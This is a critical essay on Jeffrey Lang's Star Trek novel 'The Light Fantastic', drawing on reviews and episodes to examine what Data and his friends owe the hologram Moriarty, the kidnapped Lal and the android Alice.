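Near the end of his message in the opening chapter, Moriarty asks Data, "would I be in this peculiar situation if not for you?" He pauses for an answer, but Data has none. Data has just said that Moriarty was at the Daystrom Institute "last I heard", so he knew roughly where the memory cube was but hadn't checked on it lately.

The lapse is worse because Data himself was once nearly treated as a laboratory object. In "The Measure of a Man" (1989), the cyberneticist Bruce Maddox tries to take him apart for research. According to an excerpt from *Cold Equations*, Maddox wanted Starfleet to own Data outright. DeCandido recounts Data's objection that La Forge's artificial vision is better than human sight, yet Starfleet doesn't make its other officers replace their eyes with the same device. Picard wins the case partly by warning that a ruling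 against Data could condemn a whole race of future androids to slavery. The episode aired ten weeks after the one in which Moriarty was put into storage on Data's ship, but nobody at the hearing mentions him.

### Albert Lee's accusation

Several characters in the novel blame Data and La Forge for leaving Moriarty's world unprotected, according to TV Tropes. Only Albert Lee, a rude old engineer who has retired from Starfleet, gets a reply. He berates the two friends for leaving Moriarty's program exposed when the *Enterprise*-D went down, and La Forge cuts him short by pointing out that they lost several shipmates in that disaster. Less Accurate Grandmother, which says Lang named Lee after his dog, looked the character up and found only a passing mention of an engineer called Lee in the last episode of the series.

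This answer works well for the day of the crash but poorly for the fourteen years that followed. Even on that day, the crew had some time for private concerns. In *Star Trek Generations*, Data searches the wreckage for his cat and weeps when he finds it alive. Somebody must also have recovered the cube, since it ended up at the Daystrom Institute, but apparently nobody asked how the people inside were. Data was dead for several of the later years and could not have asked then, but La Forge was alive throughout.

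La Forge also talks as if Lee were putting a piece of equipment ahead of the dead. But if Moriarty's daughters were conscious, they died in the same crash, and Lee was only asking La Forge to count them among the dead.

### Whether Data owes more than the others

Judging by their actions, Data should owe Moriarty less than his friends do. Picard made the promise in 1988 and devised the trick in 1993. La Forge worded the request that made Moriarty conscious, and one Goodreads reviewer complains that La Forge criticises everything in the novel without recognising his own part in causing the trouble. Moriarty was supposed to defeat Data, which makes Data part of the reason he exists. That is hardly a fault, but Data also helped carry out the trick.

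The case for a stronger duty rests on Data's behavior in "The Quality of Life" (1992). Riker wants to sacrifice some small repair robots, the exocomps, to save Picard and La Forge. Data believes the robots are alive and locks the transporter to stop him. He later tells Picard that Picard had defended him when his own rights were in doubt, and that the exocomps had no such advocate. In "Ship in a Bottle," which aired about two months later, Moriarty has no advocate either, but he is threatening to kill everyone on the ship, so Data can hardly be blamed for helping to stop him. It is harder to see why Data does nothing for Moriarty once the danger is over.

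Being artificial doesn't mean that Data owes more. His experience leaves him unable to plead ignorance, but Picard couldn't plead it either, since he had made the argument about slavery himself in court and understood it as well as anyone.

By 2385, though, Data can do much more than either of them. He has money, a fast ship and no Starfleet superiors, and he has just gone to great trouble to bring one artificial person back to life. The programme notes for an earlier Literary Treks interview with Lang about *Immortal Coil* list responsibility among the topics and describe Data as having gone from "being the son to being the caretaker in a sense". In *The Light Fantastic* he takes care of Lal and gives little thought to anyone else until Moriarty forces him to.

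### A father takes another father's daughter

Lang shows readers what Moriarty has taken. Every morning, Data comes home, calls out to Lal and sits in the garden with her and Alice to hear about their day. Lal always opens the curtains because she is a little afraid of the dark, which the opening chapter links to the time she "had spent in shadow". On the morning of the kidnapping, Data finds them closed. Lal had been switched off for years, much as Moriarty was, and might well have sympathised with him if he had asked for help.

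Data has also been through something similar before. In "The Offspring" (1990), as DeCandido recounts, Admiral Haftel of Starfleet worries about how Lal is growing up on the *Enterprise* and decides to move her to a research annex without Data. Her terror at the prospect sets off the failure that kills her. When Moriarty separates Lal from Data again, he doesn't know that it could kill her.

Moriarty has some reason to use threats. After he released his hostage and trusted Picard in 1988, he spent four years in storage. He got a fake universe only after he used threats in 1993. He could reasonably conclude that the *Enterprise* crew only paid attention when he had power over them, and he tells Data that he wants "leverage" in case Data calls his friends in Starfleet. Edelglass thinks Moriarty has a legitimate point of view, like all the best villains.

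But Data offers to help before he knows what Moriarty wants, on condition that he returns Lal and Alice, and then begs him to come to an arrangement. Moriarty may have had no reason to believe him. Even so, Lal didn't exist when Picard made his promise to Moriarty and was dead when Picard broke it, and Alice never served on the *Enterprise*. Whatever Data owes Moriarty, it can't be Lal's freedom. Moriarty can't plead ignorance of the pain he caused either, because he knew exactly what losing a daughter is like when he chose one as his hostage.

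The dispute is more civilised in the *Star Trek Online* timeline, to which *The Path to 2409* belongs, where the Soong Foundation files a lawsuit in place of a kidnapping. Memory Beta reports that Alyssa Cogley-Shaw, the lawyer who objects to Moriarty's imprisonment, compares Starfleet to the Obsidian Order, the Cardassian secret police. The lawsuit forces Starfleet to give its reasons and puts no third person at risk. But it comes twenty-four years after "Ship in a Bottle", and the foundation asks for custody of Moriarty, so he would still have a keeper, though a kinder one.

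In Lang's novel, nobody has brought such a case by 2385. Data would have been the obvious person to bring one, since he had won his own.

### Lal, the Countess and parenthood

Lal seems to grow fond of her captors. The Goodreads reviewer who blames La Forge picks out Lal's conversation with the Countess and a moment when the Countess holds her hand as she goes off for a nap. The reviewer admits that if Lal had Stockholm syndrome, so did the reviewer, because the crew had more or less thrown away the key to Moriarty's prison. The Countess has lost two daughters, and there is no reason to think her kindness is an act. But Lal can't leave, and the Countess stands to gain a body from the kidnapping.

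Lal wasn't entirely free at home. Jimyanni, on Goodreads, calls Data a "helicopter parent", and Patrick Hayes describes Lal's life on Orion Prime as a gilded cage. This faintly resembles what Picard did to Moriarty, since Data has also set up a comfortable place for her and decided that it is best. But Data is much less strict. Lal may well have been out all night when the novel opens, and he only worries. She also knows what he is doing and can argue with him about it, which Moriarty never could with Picard.

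Simon & Schuster's summary describes Data as coming to grips with "wanting versus having a child". He wanted Lal back, and she is now a teenager who makes fun of his disguises and, according to TV Tropes, uses long words mainly to annoy him. Lang and the hosts of Literary Treks spent about ten minutes of their hour on the segments "Written By a Dad" and "Dealing with Adolescence", going by the timings in the show's notes. Scarlett Sims, on Goodreads, liked several other characters' remarks about parenthood, and Bibliotica's reviewer finished the book with new respect for their own mother.

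Others couldn't stand Lal. Daniel Kukwa, who otherwise enjoyed the novel, wanted to slap her. The StoryGraph reviewer brettt makes the more interesting complaint that Lang treats the tantrums of twenty-first-century suburban American teenagers as a universal stage of growing up. An android presumably needn't go through it, and Data, who built her, didn't. But Lal chose to look like a human girl, is new to strong feelings, and has a father who worries constantly, so some tantrums seem plausible enough.

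### What happens to Alice

At the end of "I, Mudd", Captain Kirk leaves Harry Mudd on the androids' planet until he stops being an irritant. In Lang's version, according to Less Accurate Grandmother, Mudd is stuck there for decades. Jimyanni writes on Goodreads that Mudd corrupts one of the androids into leaving with him and becoming something of an irritant herself. Another Goodreads reviewer, Michael Gleason, describes Alice as breaking her programming and escaping. Perhaps Mudd talked her into it for his own purposes and she then developed some of her own. Making her own decisions would be a big change for Alice, since a single android called Norman coordinated all the others in the 1967 episode.

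She is working in Data's casino when he recruits her to look after Lal. She seems to be more than an employee by the time of the kidnapping, because there are three chairs at the garden table and she joins the morning conversations. Moriarty takes her along with Lal and calls her the "somewhat less charming friend".

Late in the story, Alice acts against the heroes' interests. Edelglass mentions this without details, but still found her likable and sympathetic. Mudd then regains control of her. Less Accurate Grandmother writes that the heroes allow him to enslave her again. Claire, on Goodreads, writes that La Forge and Data essentially trick her into it and leave her with no will of her own, for their convenience. Gleason could see no reason for it except to clean the slate. Edelglass was shocked that none of the heroes, not even Lal, seems to care.

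Her betrayal, the most obvious defence of handing her to an owner, can't justify it, though it might justify sacking her or keeping her well away from Lal. The punishment also looks absurd next to the treatment of Moriarty, who abducted two people and ends up with a body and his family. Even if Mudd's androids were built to serve and are content doing it, this one had left.

A more generous reading is that Lang wants readers to notice the heroes making the same mistake again. That would be a good, bitter ending, but it would work better if somebody in the book noticed too. La Forge does challenge Data over some of his ruthlessness near the end. The reviewer at Less Accurate Grandmother was glad of this, but still calls the heroes' treatment of Alice cavalier, and finds it odd that they disregard another artificial mind again in a novel about how "even Data" could do so. The opening chapter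 makes this harder to excuse, because it shows Alice as part of the household.

### Mudd and Fajo

Lang plays Mudd largely for laughs, which may be part of the problem, since the comedy makes it easy to forget that he now owns somebody. Data and La Forge suspect that he has kept himself alive, with genetic engineering and periods in stasis, because he can't conceive of a universe without himself in it. He still thinks he can con Uhura. One Goodreads reviewer found him a hoot. He is still at large when the book ends.

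Kivas Fajo is a nastier owner. In "The Most Toys" (1990), he is a wealthy collector who fakes Data's death and adds him to his hoard of unique objects. He wants Data to sit in a chair and be admired, but Data refuses until Fajo threatens to kill his own assistant. By the time of the novel, Fajo is out of prison and has become what Less Accurate Grandmother calls a "Data fanboy", but according to TV Tropes he still talks as though Data could only imitate life and never form a real connection with anyone.

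Fajo ought to know better, since his threat in the 1990 episode worked only because Data cared what happened to someone else. Fajo could answer that Data was just obeying a rule about protecting life. Data would have partly agreed at the time. When Fajo, in a cell, supposes that Data must be enjoying this, Data says that he doesn't feel pleasure and is only an android. In the novel, Data reacts to Fajo with fear and revulsion. One Goodreads reviewer thought this reaction made Fajo's cameo easily the best in the book.

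Moriarty has no doubts about Data's feelings, and his whole plan depends on Data loving Lal. He takes Data more seriously as a person than Fajo does, but he uses Fajo's method on him. Data gives up Alice, who sat at his table every morning, without much sign of regret, and this would be the best evidence for Fajo's view of him.

### Whether the novel adds anything

The harshest review comes from brettt, who thinks that Lang name-checks almost every notable *Star Trek* episode about artificial life and does nothing with them that the television series hadn't already done through Data. (brettt also considers Data the second most annoying character on the show, which can't have helped.)

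There is some truth in this. "The Measure of a Man" and "The Offspring" had already dealt with what humans owe an android, and "The Quality of Life" with what Data owes other machines. In those episodes Data is either the victim or the rescuer, but Lang makes him the one who neglected somebody and has another artificial person hold him responsible. Less Accurate Grandmother thinks the returning characters do deepen the question of what rights a mere program has. Alice is again the better evidence for brettt's view, because she raises this question and Lang seems to have lost interest in her.

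brettt also objects that Lang's noble Moriarty ignores the fact that his original creator wrote him as evil. That is true of Conan Doyle's professor. The hologram tells Picard in 1988 that he is no longer that character, and his surrender that day bears him out. He was certainly dangerous in 1993, and Lang hasn't forgotten it, since his Moriarty terrorises a father and puts a young woman's life at risk. He even announces that Lal is "in my clutches", with a knowing "as they say". The review *The Light Fantastic* suggests that he works so well because he seems aware of how close he is to being a cliché.

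Lang is easier to criticise for letting Moriarty off lightly. Moriarty never seems to face any consequences for the kidnapping, and no reviewer mentions an apology to Lal.
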